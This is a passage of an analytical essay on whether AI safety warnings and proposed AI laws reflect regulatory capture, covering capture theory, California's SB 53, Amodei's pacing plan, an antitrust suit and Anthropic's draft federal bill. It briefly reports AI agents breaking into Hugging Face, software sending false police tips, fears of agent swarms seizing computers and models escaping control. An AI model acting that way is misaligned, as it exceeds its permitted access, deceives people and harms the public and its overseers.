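But sincere concern in 2017 doesn't show that the 2026 proposals are good, or that concern still guides the company. People can both fear a technology and want to profit from it. In June 2015, while co-founding OpenAI, Altman predicted that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies."

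Sincerity may make a company harder to restrain. Two weeks after defending the companies' good faith, Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* that the world should try for a global pause but needs a plan in case it fails. Under that plan, companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as possible, then stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead to do safety research. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is equivalent to an open race for dominance, because both rest on the belief that the good side must get powerful AI first. Alexander would reply that his plan includes stopping before superintelligence. But until then, a sincere company and a greedy one would both race ahead, and outsiders would have to trust the sincere one to stop.

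#### People who gave up money

People can show what they believe by giving up money to leave a company. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million in equity. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. Kokotajlo therefore risked the money more than he lost it, but he couldn't have counted on keeping it when he refused. Coxon resigned about ten weeks before the largest share offering in history, and Alexander says that Coxon, too, probably gave up millions. Alexander gives no figure or source, and the sum would depend on how many of Coxon's shares had vested.

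Resignations over the danger of AI are stronger evidence of sincerity than anything a chief executive writes, because someone who believed the warnings were only advertising would have no reason to resign over them. They are not a fair sample of opinion inside the companies, since employees who think the danger is exaggerated have no reason to resign over it either. Recruitment also skews opinion inside the companies. Anthropic attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, so worry among its employees adds little to the evidence that AI is dangerous.

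The companies can also use a resignation for their own purposes. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention surged after Coxon's posts and grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that the companies Coxon had been accusing saw his posts as an opportunity to highlight their safety efforts.

#### Whether the plots would make sense

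Alexander has good reason to say that frightening the public is a risky way to sell software. In discussing distraction, Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that a company that tells legislators its products could kill everyone is likely to get more regulation, including of what it sells today. In June 2026 the US government did force Anthropic to take down two models.

A company could still follow a risky plan, though, and this one has not ruined Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion five months after the forced shutdown. Executives can also benefit without a plan if they say what they believe, notice that it attracts recruits and customers, and keep saying it. Alexander's argument works well against the claim that executives are carrying out a plot, but much less well against the claim that they have fallen into this habit.

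### Money on every side

People on both sides of the debate over AI warnings have money at stake, though critics sometimes write as though only those who give the warnings do. The table lists some of these interests.

| Person | Financial interest | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion | Wants slower progress and binding rules |
| Jensen Huang | Runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models | Said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology |
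| Yann LeCun | Runs a $3 billion AI company | Says he isn't worried |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | Calls talk of a slowdown fearmongering |

Charitable funders of safety research can also have financial interests in AI companies. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt had taken part. All three also pay for safety work: Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz through Coefficient Giving and Schmidt through Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, named these three organizations as its main supporters. A researcher at such a nonprofit may own no shares in any AI company but still depend on funding from people who invested in one.

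The funders' investments make it harder to treat the nonprofits as wholly independent, but this doesn't mean that the funders bought favourable research. Some may have sold or donated their shares since 2021, and Coefficient Giving gives some equity away to avoid this kind of conflict. Nonprofits also have their own interest in alarming findings, because donors have less reason to support work on a danger that has gone away. Still, nonprofits that assess Anthropic should disclose which of their donors hold its shares.

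Excluding everyone with a stake would leave very few experts on either side, but both the concern about AI and the doubts about it would remain. Turing and Wiener expressed the concern before there was an AI industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for the doubts, are university researchers.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

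The accusations about advertising and rules both appear here, but this time many of the accusers are leading advocates of AI safety, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. If the safety movement were a front for the frontier companies, its leaders probably would not attack the best-known of them just before its share sale. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed.

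*The MisAnthropic Statement* lists its signatories' jobs, which show that some have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Joseph Jacks founded an investment firm. Hendrycks has advised xAI for a salary of one dollar. Many others, such as the economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze, have no obvious commercial reason to harm Anthropic. The charge about the weakened pledge is easy to check because Anthropic published both versions of its policy, but the charge about lobbying needs more evidence than a list of distinguished names.

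Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the coalition also included accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded their movement, signed alongside Tegmark and Soares, who fear that AI could kill everyone. They could agree on the wording because it attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic and condemns only the company's behavior.

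## What regulatory capture is and where it appears in AI policy

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and the statement against the company said the regulation it lobbies for is self-serving. Regulatory capture is the more specific charge, because anyone who makes it has to explain what the public needed and what the industry did to prevent it.

### Why an industry might want regulation

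The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." This contradicts the common assumption that governments regulate to protect the public. Governments can force people to do things, which companies cannot, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power: to get subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or prices set by the government.

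Subsidies have the drawback of attracting newcomers. In Stigler's example, limits on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery. Stigler thought voters would reject the limits if asked directly, but holding a vote on every such question would be far too expensive. The cost also came to only about $25 per American, too little to make most people write to Congress.

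Stigler's main evidence was about trucks, which were taking freight from the railways by 1930. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, weight limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried goods over distances too long for trucks to compete, and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. But heavy trucks damage poor roads, so a government that cared only about the public would also have set lower limits where roads were poor.

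The biggest companies don't always gain the most from regulation. When the government shared out oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in a market.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Its most famous sentence claims too much, according to a fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket. Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, takes a milder view, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can much more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective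 than small ones can, and many small American banks closed or were sold under the costly safety rules of 2010. On this view, a barrier to rivals is a drawback to weigh against a rule's benefits.

### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler recommended working out the purpose of a rule from who gains by it. The trouble is that nearly every rule makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that this habit has led people to see capture almost everywhere. They ask an accuser to show three things:

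- what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for others to challenge
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry acted on purpose to cause the change, and plausibly caused a good part of it

In a famous 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would grow more sympathetic to the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. To show capture, a historian would have to examine what the commission went on to do.

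Their standard separates capture from ordinary lobbying and from lucky side effects. The table applies it to invented cases in which a legislature is considering safety audits for AI companies.

| Case | Is it capture? |
|---|---|
| A company lobbies against audits and loses | No, because policy did not change |
| Legislators require audits on their own initiative, and some of the company's rivals can't afford them | No, because the company did nothing to bring this about |
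| The company persuades legislators to drop a test that detects nothing | No, because the public loses nothing |
| The company persuades legislators to accept only auditors that it has trained, although others are just as good | Yes |

Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose a well-designed audit law would benefit the public by $10 billion after costs. If lobbying reduces that to $6 billion, Carpenter and Moss would call it *weak capture*, because the public still gains from the law. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss of $1 billion, they would call it *strong capture*. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is much rarer.

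Few real cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was created in 1938 and had not let in any new major American airline when Stigler wrote, but they say part of the proof is missing even there. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, objects that the standard can hardly ever settle an argument because people disagree about what the public interest is. One of Wallach's examples is the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of its officials took bribes and gifts from the industry, but its emphasis on producing more energy, which critics blamed on capture, had broad public support. Wallach adds that data on who influenced a rule often don't show whether a business captured the regulator or won the argument fairly.

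In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by the laws Congress has passed, then asking whether industry has pushed policy away from what those laws intended. This test works for a regulator applying an existing law, but it doesn't help when critics suspect that the law itself was captured, as they often do with AI.

A looser standard is also risky because, as Wallach observes, people who allege capture don't have to explain what is wrong with a policy. They can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests. Companies can allege capture too, and in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture in AI that suit the companies making them.

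### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission when he noticed an odd alliance behind old bans on Sunday alcohol sales. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists*, churchgoers who didn't drink supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they limited competition. Yandle made this into a theory of regulation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The Baptists give legislators a respectable reason to pass a law, the bootleggers' interest in its details can help keep it in force, and the two groups never have to meet. Yandle writes, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), that a carefully built regulation can protect an industry from competition while citizens believe it exists only for their benefit.

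The theory gives the Baptists a reason to check whether the law they support achieves what they want. If everyone who would have bought whisky from a shop on Sunday buys it from a bootlegger instead, the ban enriches the bootlegger without reducing drinking. The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are insincere or that alcohol is harmless.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It calls many advocates undoubtedly sincere and says it would be unfair to accuse them of directly seeking capture. But it argues that their warnings make strict laws respectable, and that the companies can then use their greater knowledge of AI to influence the details, for instance by defining legal categories so that others bear most of the cost.

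The institute also explains why the companies might want this. Five or six of them have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies under this much pressure would gain from rules that kept others out. The motive is plausible, but the institute doesn't identify an AI law that an established company shaped for this purpose, so its argument falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

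The theory can also apply to opponents of regulation. A programmer may oppose a licensing law out of a sincere belief that everyone should be free to study and share software, and a company that wants to avoid the cost of a licence may be glad to quote the programmer. The R Street Institute itself argues on principle for leaving much of AI governance to private bodies such as insurers and voluntary standards groups, an arrangement some AI companies would welcome out of self-interest.

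Dickinson (2026) makes another principled case against new rules in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written for a particular technology entrench established companies and that courts can deal with most harms from AI through general laws on injury, contract and fraud. A startup doesn't need a compliance department to obey a law against fraud. But liability works badly when the damage is greater than everything the company owns, as discussed in the argument about externalities.

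### Excluding rivals or weakening the rules

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Metcalf warns that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, defined as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf complains that only a few authors have tried to warn about it. On this account, wide support for safety rules adds to the danger because companies can exploit it.

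An industry can also capture policy by weakening or preventing rules, which Carpenter and Moss call *corrosive capture*. A company might want a strict licence for everyone if it fears new competitors, or no licence at all if it fears expensive testing. Stigler's version of the theory was mostly about keeping out competitors.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A $2 million audit would add only 0.2% to that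 cost. But this doesn't address Sacks's complaint about small custom models, whose developers spend far less.

The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers.

| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems officials discuss, for example by warning of an "AI arms race" with China |
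| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research and so influencing what academics study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, such as what data a model learned from, or publicising only good uses |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing what the public and officials read |

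One former congressional staff member thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors would have to change.

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues agree that it is too early to say so while the debate continues, and point out that industry often has technical knowledge that regulators need. The study is small, and some of its answers are out of date. For example, one expert said AI developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't commercialised their products successfully. That is no longer a reason to dismiss the possibility, given Anthropic's valuation.

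### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure these tactics by reading news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim" and hyping a technology, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. They also recorded the arguments people used to justify the tactics. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

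The totals combine two different samples. The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 they had collected because they were about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry jobs, appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second. The Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage, though reporters can't cover private meetings they don't know about.

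The categories were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. One researcher had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of a government. The team decided the label should cover only explicit threats.

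Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be biased and that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. None of the 249 instances meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because the study doesn't show that any of them changed a policy for the worse. Some, such as breaking privacy law, needn't involve changing policy. None of the 27 mechanisms is specifically about seeking strict rules to exclude rivals, so the study is much better suited to finding resistance to regulation than to finding the behaviour Sacks alleges. It does show that people in this coverage often defended the industry's position by arguing against regulation.

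### Safety techniques as a substitute for law

While Sacks suspects companies of using safety to get more regulation, Yew and Judge (2025) suspect them of using it to get less. Their paper, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, builds on a 2003 paper by the legal scholar Tim Wu about file-sharing programs such as Napster, whose designers tried to build the software so that copyright law would not apply. Yew and Judge argue that privacy and safety techniques can serve a similar purpose.

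Some techniques help a company avoid existing law. For example, if a messaging company encrypts messages so that even it can't read them, it can't hand over their contents when a court or regulator asks. The company also avoids the cost of answering such requests, but the encryption still protects users.

Companies can also influence laws that don't exist yet. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Amodei argued that the science of testing AI models was too new for legislators to be very prescriptive. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the US government that tests for risks and capabilities were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. Yew and Judge think that such arguments make the companies look like the natural technical authorities and support voluntary commitments. They add that companies can use open-weight releases to seek exemptions from the law. They also think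 that describing alignment as automatic hides the human workers it depends on and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

Yew and Judge don't claim that these techniques fail to protect anyone. A test can find a real danger even if the company that paid for it also hopes to avoid a law. Amodei's point about testing also had some basis, since METR still had doubts about Anthropic's methods two years later. But a company can abuse the argument that the science is immature by always calling for one more year of research. A company that makes the argument in good faith should be able to say what kind of test would be good enough to put into law. Amodei has since called for mandatory testing by third parties, which makes it harder to accuse him of using the argument as a permanent excuse.

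### What AI companies spend on politics

Lobbying is easier to measure than its influence on policy. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Industry also accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year.

AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Much of the money goes to *super PACs*, American groups that can spend as much as they like on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Birhane and colleagues describe one, Leading the Future, that promotes "industry-friendly policies" and is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026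 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. The first figure is one group's income for a year and the second is a single gift, so neither is a total for its side.

Leading the Future's income was more than six times Anthropic's gift, which fits the experts' fear of weak rules better than the fear of strict ones. But AI companies are paying for opposite policies, so it is misleading to describe this as capture by "the industry". The contest looks more like Stigler's account of railways and trucks, in which each side wanted the government to restrain its rival or leave its own business alone. The spending also doesn't show that either side got the policies it wanted.

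### California's SB 53

Sacks's complaint that Anthropic was damaging startups was about SB 53, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars. Most startups that build products on other companies' models are therefore exempt. The table shows which duties also depend on annual revenue.

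| Duty | Developers above the computing threshold | Those that also have over $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about a new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |

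To apply Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic first needs a statement of the public interest. A reasonable candidate is the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned from a group of experts, published in June 2025. The experts favoured more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent assessment of companies' safety claims. People can dispute those aims, but the experts set them out before the law passed, rather than afterwards to fit it.

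The next step is to show that the law departs from those aims in the industry's favour. That is hard to show if the accusation is that SB 53 excludes rivals, because a newcomer with $100 million in revenue has lighter duties than OpenAI or Anthropic even if it trains an equally large model. Anthropic had the advantage the former congressional staff member described, since it already published a safety plan and had little to change. But other leading companies had published plans too, and the small companies that had not were mostly exempt. Sacks could reasonably answer that startups will suffer if 50 states each pass a different law, but that is an objection to having many state laws, and Anthropic shared it.

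A better criticism is that the law is too weak. An earlier version would have required independent audits of large developers starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Fines can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. A company can also change its safety plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law did not stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its commitment to pause.

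The critic would then have to show that the industry caused these weaknesses. Companies did try to influence the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to accept companies' federal or European safety commitments in place of separate state requirements. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill, and technology companies had fought compulsory audits in other disputes. But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had another reason to make it milder, because Newsom had vetoed his stricter SB 1047. The companies that fought SB 1047 may therefore have indirectly weakened SB 53 before it was written.

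On this evidence, SB 53 is a poor example of a law that keeps out rivals, but it may be a case of weak, corrosive capture. To prove that it is, a critic would need to show who asked legislators to remove the audits and that the audits would have been worth their cost.

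## Whether capture makes safety rules and institutions illegitimate

Proof of capture supports some conclusions much more strongly than others. Suppose a critic proved that AI companies had persuaded California's legislators to take the audits out of SB 53. The critic might conclude that the danger is not real, that the law is bad, or that the people who shaped it had no standing to decide.

A charge of capture does not show that the danger is unreal. A critic who objects that companies got an audit dropped has, if anything, assumed that the danger is real, because dropping the audit harms the public only if the audit would have found something worth finding. A critic who accuses companies of keeping out rivals doesn't have to assume this, but hasn't disproved the danger either.

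Capture counts against a law, though often not decisively. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a captured rule is worse for the public than it should have been, but it can still be better than no rule. Even without audits, SB 53 makes developers report serious safety incidents.

The conclusion about standing has the most support. A rule or institution has *legitimacy* if the people it binds have good reason to accept its authority, which is separate from whether the beliefs behind it are true. If one football club pays the referee, every decision in a match may still be correct, but the other club would be right to refuse a second match on those terms because it can't tell whether the close decisions were honest.

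Some objections don't depend on motive. In August 2026 Sacks wrote that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China. If he is right, the delays would occur whether or not any company had asked for the agency.

### Danger and favouritism

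A hypothetical audit law shows how the first two conclusions fit together. If the danger is real, the law prevents $10 billion of expected harm. Complying costs $2 billion. If the law also favours established companies, perhaps by requiring equipment that only they own, the loss of competition costs the public another $3 billion.

| | The rule favours established companies | The rule does not favour them |
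|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Public gains $5 billion | Public gains $8 billion |
| The danger is unreal | Public loses $5 billion | Public loses $2 billion |

If a company is proven to have designed the law for its own benefit, the left-hand column applies, but either row could still apply. With these figures, the fair and unfair laws are both worth having if the danger is real and both wasteful if it is not. If lost competition cost $9 billion instead of $3 billion, the unfair law would do more harm than good even if the danger were real.

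Favouritism matters more when the danger is uncertain. If there is a 40% chance that the danger is real, the fair law gains $2 billion on average and the unfair one loses $1 billion. The fair law is worth passing if that chance is above 20%, and the unfair one only if it is above 50%. Someone who is undecided about AI risk therefore has good reason to care who wrote the law.

A rule can also favour AI companies by requiring too little of all of them. The companies then gain at the public's expense rather than their rivals', and the $10 billion of protection shrinks. Critics made both complaints about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

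### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Amodei had thought that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. By September 2026 two things had changed his mind. AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* has three parts:

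1. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside testers such as METR would get the kind of access employees have at every frontier company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
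3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible thing to tell companies that fear falling behind, but it should also make outsiders wary, because a slowdown in which no company loses ground keeps the current leader ahead.

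Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but rejects the plan's reliance on the industry. Karpf thinks every proposal benefits Anthropic, which wants governments to require everyone to run the tests it already runs. Karpf also disputes Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks, because those supervisors are there under a legal requirement backed by heavy fines. Without similar laws and fines, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

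Amodei's essay asks governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so the charge that he trusts the industry to regulate itself goes too far. Karpf's question about pay is harder to answer. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and matching staff salaries will require rich backers, who may hold a stake in it. Karpf would rather see existing regulators act, and cites Lina Khan's point that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

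### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

Competition law is the main legal obstacle to coordination among companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like one. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

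On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court, seeking an injunction and triple damages (*Buist v. Anthropic*). Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements. It describes the alleged agreement to slow down as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made such an agreement, since several executives can each say that slower would be better without agreeing to anything.

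The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their case does not depend on it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Even if private companies are right about a danger, that does not give them the authority to restrict competition.

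In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts reason this way, a company that openly asks whether coordination is lawful will be worse off than one that coordinates without asking.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The word "ruse" implies that the companies don't need the exemption for safety, and there is some support for that. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance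 from regulators.

However, a company that seeks a waiver when lawful routes already exist isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, because the risk of triple damages is an ordinary reason to want certainty. The need for a waiver also depends on what the companies want to discuss. Sharing a method for catching deceptive models is very different from fixing prices, but agreeing on how fast to release new models is much closer to it. An exemption would therefore matter most for the conversations that most resemble a cartel's, which are also the ones the public has the best reason not to exempt.

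A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree with each other. Amodei moved toward this in November, when he included a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. Under such a law, legislators would decide how much progress to give up for safety, and voters could remove them if they decided badly.

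### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess each company and its models, and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

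Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

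The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. If the law proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen it. Hashim thinks the draft is worse than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, but says the draft has better provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

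*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language, which some offices had wanted to see. He said the harm thresholds came directly from California law and would not shield companies from liability, and that the draft left states their laws on child protection and whistleblowers. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said courts should guard against its abuse. He conceded that the company should rewrite the language on state law and that the thresholds probably needed another look.

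After the forced shutdown of its two best models in June, Anthropic had a respectable reason to want a judge involved. A citizen with no shares in Anthropic might also dislike an official having the power to force a shutdown. But the standard of proof matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and blocking it for a month while experts fix the problem would cost $1 billion. Blocking it avoids $5 billion of expected damage, so it is clearly worthwhile. A judge who asked whether the damage was more likely than not would leave the model online.

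Mowshowitz accepts that governments may abuse such a power but wants them to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it in court. Cimino had compared the proposed procedure to the rules for urgent workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replies that those rules let the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer, even though workplace hazards are far less dangerous than a model that nobody can regain control of. The draft looks to Mowshowitz like a choice to put Anthropic's business interests first.

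Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, reaches a similar verdict from the opposite position. Merchant writes that Anthropic's staff and executives have stoked the public's fear of extinction, and calls the bill regulatory capture that would require the company to do very little. But Merchant misreads the bill in complaining that it would explicitly permit AI models to carry the risk of killing dozens of people. The thresholds limit when the government can block a model without making it lawful to kill 49 people, and victims could still sue.

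Merchant also says that every rogue AI incident of the summer would have been exempt from intervention, including the Hugging Face hack and a case in which Anthropic's software sent false tips to the Philadelphia police. This point is better but not quite right, because the threshold applies to the harm a model might do next, not the harm it has already done. An incident that causes little damage can still reveal a risk of much greater damage. Even so, a government lawyer with only those incidents as evidence would struggle to prove that a billion-dollar loss was imminent.

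Mowshowitz fears that people will lose control of AI, and Merchant thinks the companies profit from that fear. They could still agree that the draft served Anthropic, since that doesn't depend on which of them is right about the danger. The draft doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture because Congress has not passed it, so it was at most an attempt at capture.

The best evidence that self-interest affected the draft comes from Anthropic's earlier proposals. In June, according to The Decoder, the company wanted a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping". The October draft let evaluators certify themselves and apparently let developers choose among them. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, but it was much weaker on this point. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*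 (2026) had predicted that the June proposals would provoke accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, but in October its critics were angry that the rules were too lax.

Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after the backlash, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agreed, but still considered Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

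### Which harms count, who tests and who pays

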